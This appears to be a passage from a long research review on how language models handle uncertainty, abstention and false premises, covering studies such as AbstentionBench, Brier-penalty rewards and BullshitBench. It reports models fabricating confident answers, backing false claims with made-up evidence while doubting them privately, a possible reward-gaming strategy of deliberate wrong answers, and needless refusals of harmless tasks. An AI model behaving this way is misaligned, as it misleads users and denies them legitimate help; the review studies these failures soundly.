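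Right-or-wrong grading explains why models guess better than it explains why they sound confident, since a grader who checks only whether a date is correct will give full marks to "30 September, but I'm guessing". The confident tone may come from human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so training on their ratings rewards a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. If so, reforming the benchmarks would not remove this incentive to bluff.

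A more basic difficulty is that the penalty works only if the model's confidence is informative. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each of a set of answers, but only 60% are correct. At t = 0.75, its expected score based on that confidence is 0.80 points per answer, so it answers, but it actually loses 0.6 points on average. The penalty discourages guesses that the model can recognize as guesses, but it does nothing directly about confident errors.

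Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme ignores how serious an error is and does not cover ambiguous questions, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines. They also note that access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

The incentive account leaves out the model's internal workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study, examines them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into "features", patterns that tend to respond to a recognizable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

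This model declines to answer by default, because a user's question activates features that lead towards "I can't answer that". When the question contains a name the model recognizes, such as Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress this default and the model answers. Nothing suppresses it for the invented name Michael Batkin, so the model replies that it does not know which sport he plays. To test whether the known-subject features were a cause, the researchers artificially activated them while asking about Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess.

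The same mechanism can misfire without any tampering. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. They attribute this to his name being familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. The signal depends on whether the subject is familiar, even when the model lacks the particular fact it needs to answer. The model could therefore invent a construction date for a bridge that appears in many guidebooks, but decline to give one for an obscure bridge.

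The study covers one model, now about two years old, and a handful of prompts. The researchers wrote that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) provides some support, having found related signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Manipulating those signals could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found the signals in the base model and suggest that post-training had put them to use for refusals. It is not known whether current reasoning models work in the same way. The mechanism also offers little help when every name in a question is familiar but a necessary detail is missing.

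### Questions that should not get a definite answer

A user who asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram has not supplied the dog's weight. No amount of knowledge about the drug will produce the dose. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested twenty models on twenty sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that call for abstention. They sort these into six overlapping kinds:

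- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training, so that its information may be out of date
- questions whose answer depends on personal views or experience
- questions about a situation that leaves out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight
- questions that leave it unclear what the user wants

Abstention here includes asking for clarification, stating a caveat or pointing out the part that has no answer. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Model size hardly mattered, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) abstaining about equally often.

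To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chatbots they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where the training had made them more accurate. Giving a model more room to reason raised its accuracy further, while abstention stayed flat or fell. Some of the written reasoning expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. In one case, the model made up an assumption to replace information missing from the question, then used it to solve the problem.

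The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of post-training, so researchers can compare abstention across stages. Training on example answers and then on human preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers then reduced it, as the incentive account predicts. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply during training on example answers, before any right-or-wrong reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few such questions.

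Both kinds of model abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention, when given a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) that listed the situations calling for abstention. So in at least some of the failures, the models had the necessary ability but didn't use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so.

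The reasoning result comes from only two pairs of models from early 2025, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. The answers were also graded by a small model, which was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. Developers can change how often models abstain when they try, as Meta did when it nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated, which means acknowledging when it is uncertain or doesn't know and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

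OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer, but ordinary benchmarks score the two equally. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it doesn't settle when a model should answer. Models also have to learn written rules through training, so the training reward still matters.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One approach is to keep the reward for correct answers and add a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

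R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty.

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model whose answer has probability p of being correct maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence q = p. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for reporting 0.6 and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

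A model might exploit the reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. With the Brier penalty, this earns exactly zero, so an honest answer with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward. Not every proper scoring rule prevents this strategy. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberate error would still earn zero.

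Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. They then compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone:

| | Correctness reward only | With the Brier penalty |
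|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy, and the model's confidence went from useless to moderately useful for spotting errors. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

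On unfamiliar question sets, the untrained base model had an error of 0.40. Correctness training raised it somewhat, while the Brier penalty lowered it to 0.21, which is still high. The model trained with the penalty also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

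### Training models to say whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a simpler skill. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly and another if what it said about knowing the answer matched whether it had answered correctly. If only the match had earned points, the model could have scored well by deliberately answering wrongly and always saying that it didn't know.

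Park and colleagues made many copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards the changes that scored best. They used this method instead of the usual training algorithm because the two replies come from separate conversations.

Their main measure, d′, indicates how well "I know" separates right answers from wrong ones:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

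H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model outputs "I know", F is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model scores 0 if it outputs "I know" equally often for right and wrong answers, and about 1 if it does so for 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones.

Five small open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 after it. Qwen2.5 3B was wrong on 54% of the questions it claimed to know before training and on 30% afterwards. Without this training, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. These large models got 85% to 93% of the answers right, and their few errors may be harder to detect, so the scores do not mean that the small models are better judges of themselves in general.

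Gemini's claims about whether it knew an answer matched whether it answered correctly 90.7% of the time, the best rate of the three large models. But this measure has the same weakness as the *AwarenessBench* score for knowing one's limits. Because Gemini's accuracy was 92.7%, it would have had a match rate of 92.7% if it had claimed to know every answer.

Park and colleagues also checked whether their models had merely learned which topics look easy. They first taught a model fictional facts, then trained it to assess its own knowledge on ordinary trivia. The model became better at recognizing which of the fictional facts it had learned, and the improvement carried over to other question sets and languages. This is good evidence against the idea that the models simply judge by whether a topic is familiar, but it does not show what signal they use.

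### A warm-up with random noise

Cheon and Paik (2024), researchers at KAIST in South Korea, report in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* that networks are overconfident before they have learned anything because developers start them with random weights. To correct this, they first train the network briefly on noise paired with random labels. The noise doesn't predict the labels, so the network's confidence falls towards chance before real training begins. The journal version, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026.

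KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* says the method should help nearly all deep learning models, including generative AI, but for chatbots this is still a hope. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and became less so in post-training. Any overconfidence it had at the start had largely gone by the end of pretraining, so a better starting point might not prevent the later loss of calibration.

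### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

A model whose scores improve may have learned to detect when it is wrong, or it may have learned a substitute that usually gives the same result. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

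They used ten fairly small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. The models answered without reasoning first, so that success depended mostly on recall. For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

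consistency = 1 − H/ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to 1931 as the year a bridge opened and 1% to each of three other years. Its consistency is 0.88. If 1931 is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if another of the listed years is right, its accuracy is 0.01. A predictor that follows consistency will be confident in both cases.

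Yax and colleagues then trained each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict its accuracy before answering. On whole topics held out for testing, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy before training (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a percentage, but this step was meant to produce good predictors for closer study.

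On medical and scientific questions, the trained predictions generally followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on four-option medical questions, their correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were good where the model reliably chose the right answer and far too high where it reliably chose a wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

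In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the held-out topic, easy multiplication, closely resembled the training topics, which included harder multiplication and easy addition. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from anything in the training set.

Yax and colleagues tested this explanation by running every trained predictor on every set of questions. Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

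Consistency tracking appeared early in training. Accuracy tracking came later and, in science and medicine, worked only on the training questions. When the probe used activations from the middle of the network instead of the end, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared. The consistency signal is therefore not just a copy of the output probabilities, which the network computes at the end.

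Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the model uses information about its own state. They call accuracy tracking "third-person" because the model learns its record on a topic much as an observer would. An observer could also measure consistency by asking the same question many times, so neither signal by itself shows that the model has privileged access to its own state. People may rely on a similar cue. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgments followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

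This distinction may help explain other training results. Kadavath and colleagues' "I know" predictor worked well on new trivia questions but often badly on other tasks, which we would expect if part of what it had learned was local. Park and colleagues' success with fictional facts could also be explained if their models had learned to use the consistency of their answers as a signal, because a model that has learned a fact tends to repeat the same answer. Neither study separated the two signals, so this explanation is a conjecture.

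The experiment was limited to small models that answered without reasoning, and the trained versions could no longer answer questions, only predict accuracy. Larger models that reason before they answer might learn to detect some of their consistent errors. If the finding holds for them too, training will lower their confidence in answers they give inconsistently, but not in false answers they give consistently, unless the training data include graded answers to similar questions. A hospital that wants usable confidence estimates for answers about eye disease would then have to train and test the model on eye disease.

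## Do models notice false premises in the questions they are given?

A presupposition is a proposition that has to be true for a question to have a straightforward answer. "Why did the repair fail?" presupposes that the repair failed, and so does "Did the repair fail because of corrosion?", whether the answer is yes or no. A false-premise question is one with a false presupposition. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of asking in which year Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A good answer points out that he never won that prize.

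### Lacking the fact and failing to use it

A model that answers the Einstein question with a year may not have learned which prize Einstein won. Or it may have learned that he won the physics prize and still give a year because the question called for one. A search tool can help in the first case but will do little in the second.

To test whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, a researcher can ask about the premise directly ("Did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?") and then, in a separate conversation, ask a question that presupposes it. Suppose a model rejects 80 of 100 false premises when asked directly. When the same premises are embedded in questions, it challenges 45 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. It has failed on 50 questions. It apparently lacked the fact in 15 of them, but in the other 35, or 44% of the 80 premises it had rejected, it had the fact and didn't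 use it.

Chen and colleagues used the same approach with tasks instead of questions, comparing how often models correct false claims shown alone and inside a task. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes another version, called HAUNT, from the Rochester Institute of Technology. A model writes some true statements and some lies, checks them, and then a user presents false information to it as fact. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, who leads the research, says a model may start playing along with a statement it had identified as a lie. Gemini and DeepSeek went along with the false information more often than Claude did.

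However, asking a model directly whether a claim is true can make it look better informed than it is. Some models reject most of the claims they are asked to check, so the test has to include true claims as well as false ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check claims that questions about cancer presupposed. Without any sources to consult, it rejected 93 of 100 false claims, but also 78 of 116 true ones. Anyone who had tested it only on the false claims would have concluded that it knew the facts 93% of the time, and would then have blamed its later failures on not using them.

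### Wings, wrestlers and Olympic flags

FalseQA, an early test from 2023, includes questions with obviously false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has. Shafiei and colleagues report that recent models handle these easily. Two other collections from the same year used questions that people had really asked. (QA)² took them from a search engine, and CREPE took them from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. One Reddit user asked how power plants store electric current, but power plants don't store it. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE have a false premise.

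MultiHoax makes false premises harder to notice by requiring more than one step of reasoning to detect them. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model must work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio and then recall that no Iranian won that class. The wrong options are real Iranian wrestlers, including one who won gold in Rio at 74 kg, and the only acceptable choice is "I do not know".

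In February 2025, Shafiei and colleagues tested six models on 700 such questions about seven countries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%. Three small open models chose it between 5% and 19% of the time. Because "I do not know" might mean only that the model was unsure, a follow-up asked whether it had lacked the knowledge or had thought the question contained false information. Claude scored 23% on this step, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 25%. These are probably percentages of the "I do not know" answers, since GPT-4o's 25% is higher than its 23% on the first step. If so, Claude recognized the false premise in about 11% of all the questions.

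These models are old now, and the format put them at a disadvantage because it offered no option saying that the question was wrong. MultiHoax also doesn't include the direct question, so we can't tell how many of the failures were due to ignorance of Olympic wrestling. Because all 700 questions have a false premise, a program that always chose "I do not know" would have got full marks on the first step.

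### How firmly the user asserts the premise

A user can raise a false claim as a possibility or insist on it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed, and turned each into queries at five levels of insistence. Applied to the Aldern bridge, the levels would look roughly like this:

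- Neutral: did the 2019 repair fail?
- Mild: I have a feeling that the repair failed, is that right?
- Unequivocal: what evidence shows that the repair failed?
- Writing request: write a report on the failure of the repair.
- Writing demand: write a report that proves the repair failed, and cite authoritative sources.

The neutral query is the direct question described above, so the design compares how a model responds to a claim when asked about it openly and when pushed. Another language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral, and its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of about 400.

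All the models could answer with more or less reasoning beforehand. The table gives averages over the five levels.

| | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, with reasoning | True claims affirmed, little or no reasoning | True claims affirmed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
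| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% | 87% | 86% |

Reasoning raised the share of false claims that each model rejected by 2 to 13 percentage points. But the reasoning versions still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged on average, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report with citations. Some of Qwen 3 8B's improvement looks like a general tendency to doubt claims, because the model also affirmed fewer true claims when it reasoned. Reasoning also made responses more decisive, which hurt performance on mixed claims, where the correct response was to take neither side.

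The results for the two strongest levels need careful interpretation, because a user who asks for a report supporting a claim may want advocacy, and a model that writes it is following instructions. This doesn't excuse a model that invents evidence, since the user in these queries also asks for evidence.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its chain of thought. In 43%, the model selected favourable facts in its reasoning, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them, and in about 12% it made up evidence, almost always at the two writing levels. At least some of the time, then, the model noticed a possible problem with the claim but did not tell the user. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want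 to hear, since a firmly stated presupposition reveals what the user already believes.

### An audit of a model on the phone

Small models that run on a phone or laptop can store fewer facts, and often no larger system checks their output. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers. They gave it 150 answerable questions and 110 with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist.

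The model declined to answer or challenged the premise in 30.9% of the false-premise questions. In the other 69.1%, it made up an answer and gave a confidence of at least 80%. Three open models of similar size did this much less often on the same questions (26.4% for Google's Gemma, 12.7% for Meta's Llama and 7.3% for Ministral), so a small model can do better. The grader searched for set phrases that signal a refusal or an objection, so it may have missed some with unusual wording, but the same grader marked all four models.

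Apple's model refused only one of the 150 answerable questions (0.7%). It rarely objected to any question, whether or not its premise was false. On another task, however, it refused to summarize 18.4% of a set of harmless texts, while the other three models refused none. A low rate of needless refusals on one task is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.

Users could not have spotted the wrong answers from how they looked. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on fifteen visible features of the model's confident answers, including length, hedging and stated confidence, and it could barely tell wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.55). Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers worked much better. Confident inventions fell from 75% to 3% when the app declined to answer if the sampled answers disagreed. This method requires more computation and leaves more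 questions unanswered. Like semantic entropy, it will also miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

### Mathematical problems

A problem can ask for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 9 cm, which cannot exist, or ask how long a 120 km journey takes without giving the speed. Such problems are a cleaner test in one respect, because they contain everything needed to find the flaw. If a model can do the mathematics but misses the flaw, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

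*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites MathClean, a test of whether models can find defects in mathematical problems, as evidence that even powerful models have trouble doing so. The reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* registered flaws in questions internally but failed to use that information and did not point out the flaws.

### BullshitBench

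Some questions have premises that are nonsensical, not just false. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one from BullshitBench, Peter Gostev's test made up entirely of nonsense questions in professional language. It asks how much of the variation in a company's quarterly profit is due to the font weight of its invoice templates and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. No reference book covers whether font weight affects profits, so a model has to recognise for itself that the concepts don't fit together.

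Version 2 has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with thirteen techniques for making nonsense sound plausible. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published an account of the design and results. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) independently mark each response green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some problem but goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. The final score averages the three verdicts.

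Across 88 configurations, meaning models at particular reasoning settings, the share of clear rejections ran from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Claude models took the top eleven places. This lead was fairly new, since Claude Opus 4.1 had scored only 43%. OpenAI's models had climbed from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, while Google's had risen and then fallen. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Several companies have released newer models since then, so the order may have changed.

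Larger models tended to do better, but size explains only part of the difference in scores. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored 13%. Arena concludes that developers can train a model to reject nonsense, and that the ability doesn't come from scale alone. That seems right, and it is strong evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unable to question a premise. The scores don't show what the successful models have learned.

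### Detection or willingness to object?

The most obvious worry about the ranking is that the judges come from three of the companies whose models they grade, and may favour those companies' models. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique that reanalysed 8,000 published responses, checked for this on the benchmark's scale from 0 (red) to 2 (green). The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did on average, while the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did. Averaged over three judges, the GPT judge's higher scores add about 0.09 to OpenAI's result, but Anthropic's models led OpenAI's by 0.58. Favouritism therefore can't explain Claude's lead, which would be a little larger without it.

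The judges also disagree fairly often. Arena puts their agreement at about 80%, and Ashita Orbis finds that they were not unanimous on 30% of responses. The Gemini judge almost never used amber. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.664 when the three colours were treated as unordered categories, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for tentative conclusions. This disagreement makes differences of a few points between neighbouring models weak evidence, but it matters much less for the gap between 91% and 48%.

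Ashita Orbis's more interesting objection is that, under the rubric, a model that recognizes the nonsense, reinterprets it as a metaphor and gives a helpful answer scores zero, the same as a model that noticed nothing. One question was about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this is not a standard legal term, then offered a definition and built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave it zero. On this view, BullshitBench measures willingness to object, and the word "detection" on its charts is misleading.

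The objection is correct about what the score means, but it does not change the ranking much. Only 6% of the red responses contained explicit signs of detection, such as calling a term nonsensical. Moving all of them up to amber would raise each company's average by at most 0.06 points. A search for such phrases will miss cases where a model recognized the nonsense but did not mention it. Finding those cases would require asking the models directly whether each question makes sense, as in the test with Einstein's prize, and comparing their answers with the original responses.

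Whether the model noticed the false premise may not matter to the user, since someone who asks about an invented medical concept and receives a detailed protocol is misled either way. Ashita Orbis accepts that this is a sensible thing to measure. The distinction matters more for whether models *can* question their premises. A model that scores 48% because it notices false premises but goes along with them has a different limitation from one that doesn't notice them.

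### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning helped somewhat with factual claims, as the results from Sathyanathan and colleagues show, but it often didn't help with nonsense. Arena found that more reasoning did not reliably lead to more rejections, and that in several model families it led to fewer. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations that differed only in the amount of reasoning. With more reasoning, the score improved in 8 pairs, mostly from Anthropic, Qwen and Grok, worsened in 11, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot, and stayed about the same in 6.

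Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever they are given, so they use extra reasoning to construct an answer. Ashita Orbis instead suspects the rubric, which asks judges whether the answer outweighs the objection. Reasoning made Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer, but the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about a seventh of the variation in score changes. Gemini 3 Pro opened its reply to one question with a flat refusal when it didn't reason, but when it did, it called the question magnificent and began to answer it. Ashita Orbis reads the longer reply as evidence of deeper understanding, but it looks more like the failure Arena describes.

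Perhaps reasoning helps when the model can recall relevant evidence. A model that thinks for longer about a false medical claim may recall a study that contradicts it. There is no study about font weight and profits to recall, so the model can only use the extra thinking to develop its answer. None of these tests was designed to check this explanation.

### Objecting to sound premises

The writer Erik Larson complains of the opposite failure, that language models reopen premises that ought to stay settled. A benchmark made up entirely of bad questions, such as BullshitBench, can't reveal this failure.

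Wang and colleagues tested both whether models correct false premises and whether they wrongly try to correct sound ones. They compared several ways of getting Gemini 3 Flash and some much smaller open models to catch false presuppositions, using four sets of questions that included sound ones. A typical method has the model list what a question presupposes, check each item and answer accordingly. Others tell the model to look out for false presuppositions, or tune its instructions automatically. A language model then scored the responses from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant a clear and justified correction for false-premise questions, and no attempted correction for sound ones.

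In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. Asking the question with no special instructions gave the best results on sound questions and very poor results on false-premise questions.

Which is better overall depends on how many questions have false premises in practice. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found about 13. They therefore weighted the scores as

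V = 0.13 × V(false) + 0.87 × V(sound)

Asking questions in the ordinary way scored best on this measure. Because 13% of the sampled questions had false premises, each point lost on sound questions has to be offset by a gain of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false-premise questions. The largest possible gain on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points, so a method that lowers scores on sound questions by more than 0.6 points cannot improve the overall score. The sample had only 100 questions, and the true share with false premises could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Even at 21%, each point lost on sound questions would require a gain of nearly four points on false-premise questions.

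The weighting assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In medicine they probably aren't, because a patient who wrongly believes that a treatment is harmless is worse off than one who reads a needless correction. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law, because lay people know less about those subjects.

The models' weak point was checking whether presuppositions were true. Small models rejected true presuppositions most of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did much better on simple facts from a database about people, places and works. With web search, it accepted 76% of the true presuppositions. But if a question has three true presuppositions, and the model has an independent 76% chance of accepting each, it accepts all three only 44% of the time. On the cancer claims, reasoning raised the share of false claims Gemini rejected from 93% to 98%,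 but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 33% to 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they can't verify, treating a lack of support as evidence that a claim is false.

Some training makes models more reliable both when they call a premise false and when they call one sound. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues generated questions about photographs with both true and false premises, and trained a small model to examine the premise before answering. Before training, the model was right 84% of the time when it called a premise false and 71% of the time when it called one sound. Training raised these figures to 86% and 75%. The gains are modest, but they didn't come from simply objecting to more premises.

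A model can also object to a claim that doesn't affect the answer. KaBLE, a benchmark on knowledge and belief, includes questions in which a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. If someone says "I believe the road bridge opened in 1931. Do I believe that it opened in 1931?", the answer is yes, even if the bridge opened in 1954. Models did markedly worse on such questions when the belief was false, apparently because they corrected it instead of acknowledging it. A tutor who can't recognize a pupil's false beliefs will have trouble helping. A better reply would confirm that the user holds the belief and add that the date is wrong.

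A useful test therefore needs sound premises as well as false ones, and a score that uses both. The measure d′, which Park and colleagues used for "I know", will serve here if H is the share of false premises a model objects to and F the share of sound ones. Applied to results already described, it gives:

| | Objects to false premises | Objects to sound premises | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's model, answering questions | 31% | 0.7% | 2.0 |
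| Gemini 3 Flash, checking cancer claims without sources | 93% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, checking simple facts with web search | 94% | 24% | 2.2 |

The models did different tasks with different questions, so the table doesn't rank them, and the figure for Apple's model rests on a single needless refusal. Gemini's cancer checker caught three times the share of false premises that Apple's model did, but it was worse at telling false premises from sound ones. It caught more mainly because it had a lower threshold for objecting.

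## Do models notice, disclose and correct assumptions they make themselves?

Unlike a false premise, an assumption that the model adds is not in the user's question for the model to read and object to. To notice that it had picked the road bridge, the Aldern chatbot would have had to notice what the user had left out. A model can fail to notice such a guess, fail to tell the user about it or fail to correct it, each for different reasons.

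### Finding the missing fact

A clear request can still leave out a fact needed to answer it, like the question about a dog's medicine that did not give the dog's weight. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested whether models can tell which fact is missing.

A typical problem is missing exactly one fact, and the model has to pick from a list the question that would supply it. Some problems are school arithmetic, written in words or as equations. Others are logic puzzles about a person's character traits, or planning problems in which the model must restack blocks without knowing where one of them is.

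OpenAI's o1-preview picked a right question for 98% of the arithmetic problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. No other model did better on logic, and the best score on planning was 47%. The missing facts could be identified, since a simple search program that looked ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning.

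To check whether the models could solve these problems with all the facts, Li, Kim and Wang restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model then solved. GPT-4o's score for picking the right question rose from 24% to 33% on planning but did not change on logic. The researchers conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to identify what information it is missing. The logic result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A complete logic puzzle has a true-or-false answer, and a model had to get only one version of each puzzle right, so a model that guessed would have passed the check at least half the time. GPT-4o passed on all 1,150 puzzles, so the check excluded none of them.

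The list of possible questions also gave the models a clue that something might be missing. In another test, they had to solve each problem or reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, but GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Recognizing that a fact was missing was also only weakly correlated with recognizing which one, at about 0.1 for logic and planning and under 0.3 for arithmetic. These experiments ended in March 2025, and newer models may well do better.

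### Early guesses that persist

A model that doesn't ask for missing details may still recover if they turn up later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this by breaking complete instructions into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The fifteen models tested were not told that more details were coming.

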